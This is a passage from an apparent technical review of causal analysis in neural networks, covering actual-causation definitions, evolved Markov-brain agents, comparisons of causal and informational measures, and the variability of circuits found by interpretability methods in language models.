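Juel and colleagues left open whether a cause of a cause is itself a cause of the final event. The boulder and hiker from an earlier section show the difficulty. Unit R is on if the boulder rolls. Unit D, which stands for the hiker ducking, copies R. Unit L, which stands for the hiker surviving, is on if D is on or R is off. Because the formalism links consecutive steps, a relay unit, R′, has to carry R's value so that it reaches L at the same time as D's. When the boulder rolls, every unit is on. L then works like the last gate in the first table, so its cause is D, with 0.415 bits. The cause of D is R, with 1 bit, so tracing backwards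 from the hiker's survival leads to the boulder. Yet L is on whether R is on or off, so comparing R directly with L two steps later gives 0 bits. Albantakis and colleagues mention such direct comparisons as an option, but note that these comparisons ignore what happened in between.

Under Halpern's 2015 definition, whether the boulder causes the survival depends on whether the model includes the relay. Without the relay, the boulder causes the ducking and the ducking causes the survival, but the boulder does not cause the survival, because turning R off leaves L on whatever else the researcher holds fixed. With the relay, the researcher can hold R′ on while turning R off, which turns off D and then L, so the boulder counts as a cause even though the network's behaviour has not changed. Halpern describes a similar reversal for a train that takes one of two tracks that later rejoin. To avoid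 such reversals, Halpern proposes disregarding abnormal situations. R′ on with D off is one, since the network never reaches it by itself. Transformers carry copies of earlier information forward in the residual stream, so anyone who applied the definition to them would often face this choice.

Lewis's definition makes causation transitive, so a cause of an event's cause is always a cause of the event. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) shows that the Halpern-Pearl definition does not. Beckers and Vennekens write in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation* that most current approaches reject transitivity because it caused so much trouble for Lewis, but that the idea has never lost its appeal. It seems safest to treat a traced history as a list of the states behind each successive step. The list doesn't establish whether an early state made a difference to the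 final output, but a researcher can test that by changing the state and rerunning the network.

### The cost of an exact answer

Halpern proved that even deciding whether one component's value is a cause is NP-complete under the 2015 definition, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Checking a set of components is at least as hard, because this also requires ruling out its smaller subsets. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues showed that under the 2005 definition, the problem belongs to a still harder complexity class.

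The check is easier for fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to show how the failures of individual parts combine to make a system fail. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that it takes only polynomial time under the 2015 definition. Neural networks do not generally have such a convenient form, because negative weights allow one unit to cancel another.

The full analysis by Albantakis and colleagues treats every group of units as an event and every group one step earlier as its possible cause. With n on/off units, there are 2ⁿ states to set and (2ⁿ − 1)² pairs of groups to compare, not counting the ways to divide each pair. There are about 65,000 pairs for 8 units and a trillion for 20.

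Mathematical shortcuts help in special cases. For a unit that turns on when at least k of its equally weighted inputs are on, Albantakis and colleagues proved that the cause of its being on is always a set of k inputs that are on, so no search is necessary. But trained networks rarely have equal weights, and their activations are usually continuous.

*Actual Causation*, from the Center for Sleep and Consciousness, demonstrates the method on a small network that classifies iris flowers from a string of ten bits. It treats activations above 0 as on and all others as off, so 0.01 and 5 count as the same state. Even with this simplification, the full analysis has so far been possible only for rather small networks.

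### A faster search for Halpern-Pearl causes

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* makes an exact search practical for somewhat larger problems. The causes it finds are on/off features of the input, not units inside the network. The user supplies a causal model of how the features influence one another, and the network makes a prediction from them.

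In the paper's example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more means high risk. The applicant has high expenses and a negative cash flow. Changing the expenses and letting the other features respond lowers the score to 0.41, so the high expenses are a cause of the high-risk decision. Changing the cash flow alone does not reverse the decision, because for this applicant it also creates an unsecured exposure. Changing the cash flow while holding the exposure at its actual value does reverse the decision, so the negative cash flow is also a cause.

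A brute-force search must give each feature one of three roles: part of the supposed cause, fixed at its actual value, or free to respond normally. With n features there are about 3ⁿ combinations, or 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 features. The new method, CausEx-BaB, combines two techniques to avoid testing most of them individually.

The first is bound propagation. For features whose role is undecided, the method uses a range that covers both possibilities and calculates the range of values each unit could then take. For example, if a and b both lie between 0 and 1, a ReLU unit that computes 2a − b must lie between 0 and 2. Repeating this through the layers gives a range that must contain every possible score.

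The second is branch-and-bound. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, no combination reverses the decision, so the method discards them all. If the whole range is below 0.5, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it splits the problem by deciding the role of one more feature. In the loan example, giving the applicant a guarantor produces a range of 0.35 to 0.83. After one split, both ranges lie at or above 0.5, so the missing guarantor is not a cause.

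The researchers tested the method on artificial problems with a limit of 180 seconds per run. It finished every run with up to 28 features, while brute force did so only up to 20. With 20 features, the method's median time was 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 for brute force. At 30 features, a third of the method's runs exceeded the limit, and at 34 all of them did. Enlarging the neural network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units had little effect on the time in tests with ten features.

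Of the 115 completed runs, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so a method that reports only one would often leave out alternatives. Another 18.3% had none. An output counted as different only if it changed by more than 0.3, so a higher or lower threshold could affect which outputs have causes.

The researchers also applied the method to a network trained to flag households for checks on errors in US food assistance payments. They based the causal model of the inputs on the programme's regulations. Ignoring the links between inputs raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were then spurious according to their model. Even 23 causes may be too many for a useful explanation. The list is guaranteed to be complete only if the model of the inputs is right.

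For causes inside a network, the weights would supply the causal model, so nobody would have to guess it. But internal activations are usually continuous, and the method relies on having only two values to consider for each variable. The paper acknowledges that with continuous values, one would first have to specify which changes to allow and what makes a cause minimal.

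## Small evolved agents measured in every way at once

An exact causal analysis is feasible when a network has only a few on/off units. Two studies used such networks to compare, on the same agents, causal measures with measures that require less computation. Both studies used Markov brains, in which simulated evolution determines which units connect and what logical function each unit computes. The wiring therefore differs from agent to agent, so structural measures can detect more than in a standard network with fixed connections between layers.

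### Catching and avoiding blocks

Juel and colleagues evolved agents that move left or right along the bottom of a small grid while a block falls diagonally towards them. Each agent is three squares wide and has a sensor at each end that turns on when the block is directly above that sensor. It has to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others, and in every condition it needs some memory to tell which way a block is moving.

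| Condition | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Sensors | Final agents scoring at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 3 | 2 | 49 of 50 |
| Hard task | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 | 48 of 50 |
| One sensor | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 of 50 |

Each condition had 50 populations of 100 agents, which evolved for 30,000 generations. Most of the results for the one-sensor condition come from the 11 successful agents.

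The wiring partly reflected the difficulty of the conditions. Connections among the internal units were densest with one sensor, less dense in the hard task and sparsest in the baseline. The density of connections into the motor units, however, hardly differed. Only units that connect to a motor can be direct causes of its state, so someone who looked at these densities might have expected the direct causes to be similar too. Instead, the hard task and the missing sensor changed them in opposite directions:

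| Compared with the baseline | Hard task | One sensor |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct causes of actions** | | |
| Causal strength of internal units | lower | higher |
| Internal units' share of the total | similar | higher |
| Number of units in the causes | higher | lower |
| **Causes traced back up to 15 steps** | | |
| Causal strength of internal units | higher | higher |
| Internal units' share of the total | similar | higher |
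| Length of the causal history | higher | higher |

Juel and colleagues attribute the direct causes they found to the demands of each condition. An agent in the hard task has to sort four block sizes with the same few movements, so the right movement depends on the states of more units. An agent with one sensor has to remember earlier inputs to make up for the missing one. This explanation is plausible, but the results don't quite match their prediction. They had expected internal units to contribute more to actions in both of the harder conditions, but in the hard task the direct contribution fell.

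Tracing the causes backwards gave results closer to the prediction. In both harder conditions the causal histories were stronger and lasted longer, which fits the greater need for memory. But this restored the order of difficulty that the density of internal connections had already shown. Juel and colleagues acknowledge that having more internal units with denser connections could alone explain the longer histories. The direct causes are therefore better evidence that causal analysis adds something.

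### How much the block-catching result supports

The direct causes differed even where connection density was the same, as one would expect if evolution changed the logic of the units. For instance, the OR and AND gates in the earlier examples both have two incoming connections, but their causes differ in strength. A list of each unit's logical function would reveal this difference, so the result is evidence against density as a summary, but not against using structural knowledge.

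Part of the one-sensor result may also come from the convention of dividing each cause's strength equally among its units. If every sensor and internal unit belonged to the cause, the internal share would be 4/6, or 67%, with two sensors and 4/5, or 80%, with one, even if the internal units worked as before. This convention cannot explain the hard-task result, because those agents had the same number of sensors as in the baseline.

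The researchers also selected the one-sensor group more strictly, keeping only the best fifth of its agents. This matters because causal measures tended to rise as agents improved in an earlier study of the same game, *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats Exposed to Environments*, by Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014), so they also compared tasks using subsets of agents with similar scores. In the task that needed the most memory, the number of irreducible causal mechanisms had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with performance.

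Juel and colleagues computed structural and dynamical measures but no informational ones, so their results cannot test the part of their claim about information. The 2014 study offers some evidence on that part, but it is mixed. Predictive information, which can be calculated from recordings alone, grew as the agents evolved. Like several of the causal measures, it was highest in the task that needed the most memory. But in two easier tasks, the mutual information between sensors and motors peaked early and then fell as the agents developed more memory.

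For the general claim, Juel and colleagues cite *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (Marshall, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which analysed a model of cell division in yeast. In the model, nine on/off units represent proteins. Earlier researchers had found that the model reaches its normal resting state from 378 of its 512 starting states, and from all 512 when four of the proteins are held fixed. Marshall and colleagues examined the network in that resting state and found that these four proteins do not form an irreducible cause together. Individually, they take part in causes about as often as the other proteins do, but more of the network's mechanisms act on them. Of the 49 irreducible mechanisms, 42 constrain the future state of at least one of the four, and only 30 constrain that of any other protein.

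The finding is a good example of what causal analysis can reveal, because a convenient place to control a network from outside may not be where the network controls itself. Marshall and colleagues claim that dynamical and informational measures would miss this, but they support the claim mainly by argument rather than by testing it. The four proteins were identified through an intervention, so the contrast is between two kinds of causal analysis.

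### Ninety-seven agents that all complete their paths

In 2021, Albantakis made a broader comparison, studying only agents that solved their task so that they would not differ in success. The agents had to follow a winding path on which symbols marked left and right turns. In the first condition, the meaning of the two symbols never changed. In the second, their meaning changed at random between trials, so an agent had to find out what they meant and remember it. The third condition was the same as the second but used four symbols.

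Evolution ran 50 times in each condition. Fifty agents from the first condition, 31 from the second and 16 from the third completed every path, and all 97 also completed two new paths. They had up to five sensors, four internal units and three motors. In every condition, some agents had feedback loops between internal units, while others had no loops except from a unit to itself.

Agents with similar success could behave differently. They could make up for poor memory by spending extra time, and two agents in the four-symbol condition ignored the turn symbols. Differences between measures can therefore reflect differences in the agents' behaviour as well as in how their networks produced it.

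The most direct comparison used one formula with two sources of data. The measure, a candidate measure of autonomy, is the uncertainty about an agent's internal and motor units that remains after the last four sensor states are known:

A = H(internal and motor units now | last four sensor states)

These agents are deterministic, so anything their recent inputs don't determine must depend on their own earlier state. Measured on recordings, A was close to 0 bits when the symbols had fixed meanings and about 1 bit in the other two conditions. It hardly varied among agents in the same condition. Albantakis suggests that the 1 bit is the agent's memory of which symbol means left.

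When Albantakis started the agents in random states and gave them random inputs, the same formula produced values that varied widely within each condition. This interventional version had a correlation of 0.70 with the recorded version. Since the recorded version was almost constant within each condition, the correlation must come mainly from the difference between agents that needed to remember the symbols and agents that did not. If the recorded version were exactly 0 in one group and 1 in the other, the squared correlation, 0.49, would be the share of the interventional version's variation that lies between the groups. The recorded version would not capture the other half, which would be variation among agents facing similar demands.

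Other pairs of measures agreed more closely:

| First measure | Second measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy A, recorded | Autonomy A, interventional | 0.70 |
| Predictive information (recorded) | Effective information (interventional) | 0.78 |
| Integrated information, summed over mechanisms | Size of the largest strongly connected component | 0.80 |
| Autonomy A, recorded | Predictive information (recorded) | 0.85 |
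| Autonomy A, interventional | Effective information (interventional) | 0.93 |
| Number of distinct transitions | Entropy of the recorded states | 0.93 |
| Predictive information (recorded) | Entropy of the recorded states | 0.99 |

Two measures from the same kind of data tended to agree better than a recorded measure did with its interventional counterpart. But several of the high values follow from the definitions. In a deterministic agent whose inputs are mostly predictable, predictive information must be close to entropy. The two interventional measures in the fifth row would be identical if A included one earlier sensor state instead of four.

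The third row shows that a simple structural measure can partly replace a causal one. Integrated information measures how far a mechanism's causes and effects exceed those of its parts, and computing it requires an exhaustive causal analysis. A researcher can read the size of the largest group of units connected in loops off the wiring diagram, and this size accounts for 64% of the variation in summed integrated information (0.80²). Someone who only wanted to find the agents with the most complicated causal structure could use it instead and avoid most of the work.

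One causal measure, the internal units' share in the direct causes of the agent's movements, correlated with none of the other proposed measures of autonomy and varied widely within every condition. To calculate this share, Albantakis divided the strength of each cause using Shapley values instead of equally, which avoids one arbitrary step in the earlier study. Albantakis concludes that the share captures an aspect of autonomy that the other measures do not.

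In the agents mentioned earlier, intervention also reversed the order in which Lempel–Ziv complexity ranked the three task conditions, and the condition with two symbols of changing meaning then came highest. Albantakis infers that the environment accounts for nearly all the complexity in agents that needed no memory for symbols, while the other agents were capable of more complex activity than they showed during the task.

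### What a low correlation proves

A low correlation between two measures shows that they are not interchangeable for a particular group of networks, but it does not show which one better indicates what drives the output, or that intervention is why they differ.

Measures that all use observed data can disagree just as much. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compared six measures on unperturbed simulations of eight-node networks. Five were candidate measures of integrated information and the sixth was a related measure of information flow. No two agreed consistently across all the analyses. *Beyond integrated information* (2019) examined four such measures and found that they respond to different combinations of effects, so they do not approximate a single quantity.

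Even the observed counterpart of a causal measure may not be unique. Mediano and colleagues explain this with an early version of integrated information, which compares a whole network X with its parts M₁, M₂ and so on. If 0 marks the earlier state and 1 the later one, two ways of writing it are

- I(X₀; X₁) − Σ I(Mₖ,₀; Mₖ,₁)
- Σ H(Mₖ,₀ | Mₖ,₁) − H(X₀ | X₁)

The second expression exceeds the first by Σ H(Mₖ,₀) − H(X₀). This difference is zero when a researcher sets every earlier state equally often, because the parts are then independent, but they may not be independent in recordings. If two units always agree and are on half the time, each has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair also has 1 bit, so the two expressions differ by 1 bit. A causal measure could therefore correlate well with one of its observed versions and poorly with another.

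The two versions of A avoid this problem because they use the same formula. The internal units' share does not, because it is a ratio and most of the measures it failed to correlate with are amounts. An agent whose internal units contribute 0.5 bits out of 1 has the same share as one whose internal units contribute 1 bit out of 2. The share also concerns only the causes of movements, while predictive information describes the whole network. A fairer comparison would use the information that internal units carry about the next movement once the sensors are known, which can be calculated from recordings. Albantakis did not include this measure, so the lack of correlation does not settle whether observed data could have revealed the same thing.

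Correlations also depend on which networks are in the sample. *Moving Past the Minimum Information Partition* (2016) found weaker correlations between measures of integrated information across 15 networks than across 100. Across the 100, all five of the measures that were quick to compute were significantly correlated. Albantakis pooled the 97 path-following agents from three tasks, and a pooled correlation can differ from the correlation within each group, as with the neurons that Amjad and colleagues ranked within and across layers.

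Another difficulty is that interventional measures include situations that an agent never encounters. The path-following agents have one sensor that turns on when they are on the path and another that turns on when they are off it. Random settings turn both on a quarter of the time, even though that is impossible on a real path. Two agents that respond differently only to this input would have different interventional scores but behave identically on every path. Such differences may account for some of the variation that recordings missed.

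Chicharro and Ledberg (2012), in *When Two Become One*, note that brain researchers often want to know how connections produce a system's natural activity, not what happens after a disturbance changes it. They show that in many systems one cannot express how connections produce natural activity as the causal effect of one part on another. Whether to include unnatural states depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how an agent would cope with a broken sensor should include them, while someone explaining how it follows a path may prefer to leave them out.

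Instability can also lower a correlation. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the integrated information of whole networks with four and five units. In one network, making one unit less reliable by an arbitrarily small amount lowered the value from 1.13 bits to 0.33. They found 849 such jumps in 400 random networks, and almost all changed the value by at least a quarter. The jumps occur because the calculation first selects the weakest way to cut the network and then measures the damage from that cut, so a slight change in the network can change which cut is selected. Two networks that work in almost the same way can therefore get very different scores on a causal measure, although Albantakis used an earlier version of the theory, which may behave differently.

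### Comparing a measure with known influences

Neither study of evolved agents had an independent standard for deciding which measure was right. One possible test, which neither study reports, is to reset the internal units during a task. If an agent's movements depend more on its internal units, resetting them should change its movements more often than in an agent with a low internal share.

In *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?*, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami (2020) compared transfer entropy with the direct influences between neurons in evolved Markov brains. They evolved 16-neuron brains to detect motion or locate sounds, and kept those that performed perfectly, 98 for motion and 71 for sound. From each brain's connections and logic, they worked out which neurons directly influence which others. They then recorded the brain's activity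 on every possible input and treated any transfer entropy above zero as evidence of influence.

| Average per brain | Motion detection | Sound location |
|---|---|---|
| True influences found | 73.1% | 78.7% |
| Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Correct links reported | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| False links reported | 19.0 | 45.1 |

The low false-alarm rates are misleading because most pairs of neurons in these brains have no direct influence on each other. Of the links inferred from transfer entropy, only about 26% were correct in motion detection and 18% in sound location. Some links were reversed, running from a neuron to one that influences it. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms but increased the number of true links missed.

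The brains were deterministic and the researchers recorded every neuron, so the errors did not come from noise or missing data, and repeating the trials would only have produced the same data. XOR-like logic hid some true links, and accidental correlations, for example between neurons that fire periodically, produced the false ones. The test covers only pairs of neurons one step apart, and its reference map is approximate. Even so, it supports the claim of Juel and colleagues more strongly than the correlations do, because it shows an informational measure giving wrong answers about influence, not just different ones. However, the right answers used for comparison came from the brains' full wiring and logic.

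Interventions have a clearer advantage when some units are hidden. He and colleagues proved that, in one family of noisy networks, unrecorded units affect the recorded data only through the product of their reliabilities, however long the recording. Recordings therefore cannot distinguish reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 from 0.64 and 0.5, since both products are 0.32. This leaves about a third of the network's integrated information undetermined, but a single intervention on a hidden unit can separate the two cases. The problem is common in neuroscience but matters less for artificial networks, where researchers can usually record every unit.

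### From a dozen units to trained networks

The block-catching agents have at most eight units and the path-following agents at most twelve. Each unit is either on or off, and most units follow a logical function that evolution selected individually. A language model has continuous activations, and training adjusts all its weights together. Whether two measures correlate in these agents is therefore weak evidence of whether they correlate in a language model.

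Repeating the comparison at a larger scale would require different causal measures. *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) notes that the computation needed to calculate integrated information grows exponentially with the number of units. For language models, it substitutes a quantity that takes less computation, which measures causes and effects but drops the test of whether they are irreducible. That test distinguishes a group acting together from several units acting separately, so results for the substitute would not confirm or refute results for the original.

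Ablation is a more practical standard, and *Shannon observables* (2025) used it on small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The study removed each neuron in three hidden layers of five neurons, over ten training runs, and compared the loss of accuracy with five standard measures of importance. None of the five correlated significantly with the loss in all three layers. This agrees with the results from evolved agents, but many of the neurons were nearly always at the limits of their range, which left little variation for measures of activity to detect. Removing single neurons is also an imperfect standard, as Fakhar and Hilgetag showed with their Space Invaders network.

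Interventions work in much larger models. He and colleagues tested 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters and confirmed 220 of them with a guaranteed limit on the risk of error. They found that relying on simple estimates from 100 prompts meant accepting false claims 38% of the time when the true value was just below the threshold. The tests established which attention heads were enough to carry an answer, but did not compare them with the heads that measures of wiring, correlation or information would have identified. Nobody appears to have compared all four kinds of measure on a large trained network.

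## Similar inputs and identical outputs with different causes

A network can produce the same output at two moments from different causes. A component can have a large effect on the output for one input and none for a very similar one. The network can also use different components for different examples of the same task. A researcher can show either of the first two by rerunning only the inputs in question with the component changed. Showing the third requires comparing many runs, and noise in the method can then look like a difference in mechanism.

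### One movement, two sets of causes

Juel and colleagues evolved agents to catch blocks. One agent moved right at time steps 15 and 32, each time with its first motor off and its second on. Its first sensor, which connects directly to both motors, was off just before both movements, but the sensor's state was among the causes of only the second.

In the first movement, as traced earlier, the second sensor and internal unit D caused the first motor to be off, with a causal strength (α) of 1.415 bits. The second sensor and units B and C caused the second motor to be on and also caused the joint state of the two motors, each with a strength of 0.415 bits.

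A sensor can be a cause at one moment and not at another, even if its state and connections are the same. For example, suppose a simpler unit Y turns on if D is on, or if E is on while the sensor S is off.

| Moment | S | D | E | Y | Y if S had been on | Actual cause of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | off | on | off | on | on | D being on |
| Second | off | off | on | on | off | S being off and E being on |

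Y is on in five of the eight possible input states, so each of these causes has an α of log₂(8/5), or 0.68 bits. The wiring is the same at both moments, and so is the average effect of S, since switching S changes Y in a quarter of all input states. But switching S on in each run separately distinguishes the two moments, and it takes only two extra runs. The full formalism is needed only when a single change might miss a cause, as with overdetermination.

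Albantakis's talk *A quantitative account of agents and their actions* presents the agent's two movements under the heading "Same action, same agent, different causes". It contrasts reflexes, which sensors cause, with autonomous actions, which internal units cause. The agent's first movement is a mixture of the two, because its causes include one sensor and three internal units.

The example supports the claim that measures of a whole agent can miss what caused a particular action. It does not count against every measure based on observed data, because some also describe one moment at a time. Juel and colleagues cite informational work of this kind by Lizier and colleagues and by Beer and Williams. But such measures are still limited by their data. In the copied-coin network, a moment-by-moment version of mutual information would assign unit B 1 bit about the output on every run, although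 B never affects the output.

The example also doesn't show how often causes vary. Juel and colleagues averaged over all of an agent's distinct transitions when they compared groups of agents, and they left the question of how causes change with the block's size or direction to future work.

### Two inputs that look alike

A component's effect can also differ between two nearly identical inputs. Suppose a unit computes y = ReLU(a + b − 1), so its output is a + b − 1 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The last column gives the gradient-based prediction of how much y drops when a is set to 0.

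| a | b | y | y with a set to 0 | Actual drop | Predicted drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The activity of a rises by only 0.2 from the first row to the second, but removing a changes nothing in the first row and removes the whole output in the second. From the second row to the third, a stays the same, but its effect becomes four times as large because b has increased. The activity of a therefore cannot determine its effect. The gradient distinguishes the first two rows, but it predicts a drop of 0.4 in the second, which is more than the whole output.

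In this example, with b at 0.7, the actual effect stays at zero until a reaches 0.3 and then grows steadily, without a jump. A small change in the input abruptly changes the final answer only if a later step turns the small difference into a choice, for instance by checking whether y is above zero.

Networks can learn to make such choices based on a single token. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue tokens and could otherwise be identical. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the final token and answer with whatever followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised.

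Seven of ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but left the memorised answers intact, while ablating the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. The same heads were therefore necessary on one prompt but not on another that differed by one token. The researchers designed the task to encourage this separation, so the result shows that transformers can learn to separate the two rules this way, but not that language models usually do.

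In real language models, effects also vary from one input to the next. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found this variation in GPT-2 small even with exact patching, on both the indirect object task and a number-comparison task. Some of the variation between prompts therefore comes from the network itself rather than from approximation error.

### One task, many circuits

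If effects vary between inputs, a circuit's components may vary too. Li and Subramani measured this in five language models on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they built a circuit from the 10% of components with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

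They used this to measure two properties, reuse and the specificity gap. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy on a task drops after removing its own circuit than after removing another task's circuit, on average. If removing addition's own circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing the other tasks' circuits lowers it by an average of 40, the gap is 20 points.

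| Parts of the circuit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons in MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons in MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks recur across examples of a task, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance on that task almost as much as removing its own. Circuits of neurons are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur from example to example.

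The small number of large components could explain both their high reuse and their low specificity. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so 10% of all components is about 23. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models. Two circuits that each contained 23 of the 26 MLP blocks would have to share at least 20, whatever the examples or tasks.

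The components that all tasks share also seem to have general functions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text regardless of the prompt. When two tasks' circuits were compared, the components found in only one of them were usually no more task-specific than the shared ones. Addition was an exception, since ablating the components exclusive to its circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

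Conversely, low reuse of neurons can make the examples seem to share less than they do. If each example's circuit were a random tenth of the neurons, practically none would appear in half of 1,000 examples, so the expected reuse would be about zero. Ablating the few neurons that did recur removed about half of the models' accuracy, beyond the loss from ablating as many random neurons. The examples therefore seem to share a small, important set of neurons, while a much larger set varies between them. The indirect object task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

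Using sparse autoencoder features did not give circuits that were both consistent and specific. In Gemma 2 2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. All the models had at most 4 billion parameters and none of the tasks required several steps, so the results could differ for larger models or harder tasks.

### Two methods, two circuits

The choice of scoring method changed the circuits more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching had an overlap of 0.23, or 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Two circuits of 100 components each would share about 37 components at an overlap of 0.23 and about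 72 at 0.56.

The methods may disagree partly because they estimate different quantities. Li and Subramani applied relevance patching to the corrupted input, where it approximates the effect of restoring clean activations, while EAP-IG averages gradients over points between the corrupted and clean inputs. Restoring and corrupting a component can have very different effects when the two inputs are far apart, so even perfect versions of the two methods might choose different components.

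Sometimes, though, one circuit reproduces the behaviour less well than the other. Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC, which removes a connection if patching it changes the output by less than a set amount. On a copying task, the overlap between the two methods' circuits ranged from 0.28 to 0.60. In models with at least 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits answered about 90% of examples correctly, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size answered 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many connections to recover half of these models' accuracy. Researchers should therefore check that both circuits reproduce the behaviour before interpreting a difference between them.

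### What averaging over prompts hides

Most methods score each component on many prompts, average the scores, and keep the components above a cutoff. Averaging can make two different mechanisms look the same. For example, a network that uses head A on half of its prompts and head B on the other half can get the same average scores as a network that always uses both heads equally.

| Network | Head | Effect on first half | Effect on second half | Average |
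|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Separate routes | B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shared route | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared route | B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages are identical, so both networks get the same circuit. A cutoff of 0.6 would exclude both heads from it, even though each head in the first network is decisive on half of the prompts. Keeping the score for each prompt reveals the difference and requires no extra computation.

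*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, and recommends searching for each template's circuit separately. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for the indirect object task one prompt at a time. The circuits formed well-defined clusters that depended on how the prompt was built. Attention heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which Franco and colleagues interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. Across several languages, models reused the same components for the task, but the signals between those components were often language-specific.

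A circuit diagram that lists only components would not show that difference, because the same head can appear in every cluster while responding to different information. The ACC++ method is also relevant to whether experiments are necessary, because it traces these signals from one ordinary run without patching.

The cutoff can create false differences between searches. Suppose two connections have true average effects of 0.101 and 0.099, the cutoff is 0.100, and estimates typically miss by 0.005 because the sample of prompts is limited. The search will keep the first connection about 58% of the time and the second about 42% of the time, so two searches can easily choose different connections even though the connections have almost the same effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* argues that any method with these steps will amplify small fluctuations. It suggests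 that a comparison weighted by importance might find a stable core with a changing periphery, which would fit the neuron results of Li and Subramani.

Some of the instability comes from the particular method used. EAP-IG finds noticeably different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same distribution. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a revised method, CEAP. Its circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and often more stable, and they reproduced the models' behaviour about as well.

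### Separating mechanism from noise

Makou and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether different circuits reflect different mechanisms, using five Pythia models. In their task, a sequence of six words appears early in the prompt, the first five recur at the end, and the model has to predict the sixth. The task stayed the same across five conditions, but the words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples per condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

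Structure alone suggested that the bands used different circuits. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and in all but the smallest model, the circuits for rarer words were larger. But repeated searches within a band also found different circuits. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band. Circuits from different bands differed by only 0.01 to 0.03 more on the Jaccard index than circuits from the same band. Without the repeated searches, almost all of the disagreement could have been mistaken for an effect of word frequency.

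To test whether even the small remaining difference mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions. They added the connections that only one condition had selected and measured how much accuracy improved on each condition:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the condition where the connections were found

A transfer efficiency near 1 means that the added connections help across conditions, and a value near 0 means that they help only on the condition where the search found them. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by 0.733 on the others, for a transfer efficiency of 97%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.010. Transfer efficiency ranged from 81% to 97% across the five models.

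The transformers with two cues show what results the same procedure gives when there is a real difference. Ablations had already shown that the two rules depended on different parts of these models.

| Measurement | Word frequency, five Pythia models | Copying or memorised table, six small transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of repeated searches in one condition | 0.39 to 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between conditions | 0.37 to 0.76 | 0.21 |
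| Transfer efficiency | 81% to 97% | −6% |

This comparison matters because a failure to find specialisation is weak evidence against it unless the method can find it when it exists. The comparison also shows that no fixed level of overlap separates the two cases. An overlap of 0.37 between conditions is low, but repeated searches within one condition in that model reached only 0.39.

A separate intervention supported the same conclusion. Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt to another and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In models with at least 160 million parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time, with almost equal rates within and between bands.

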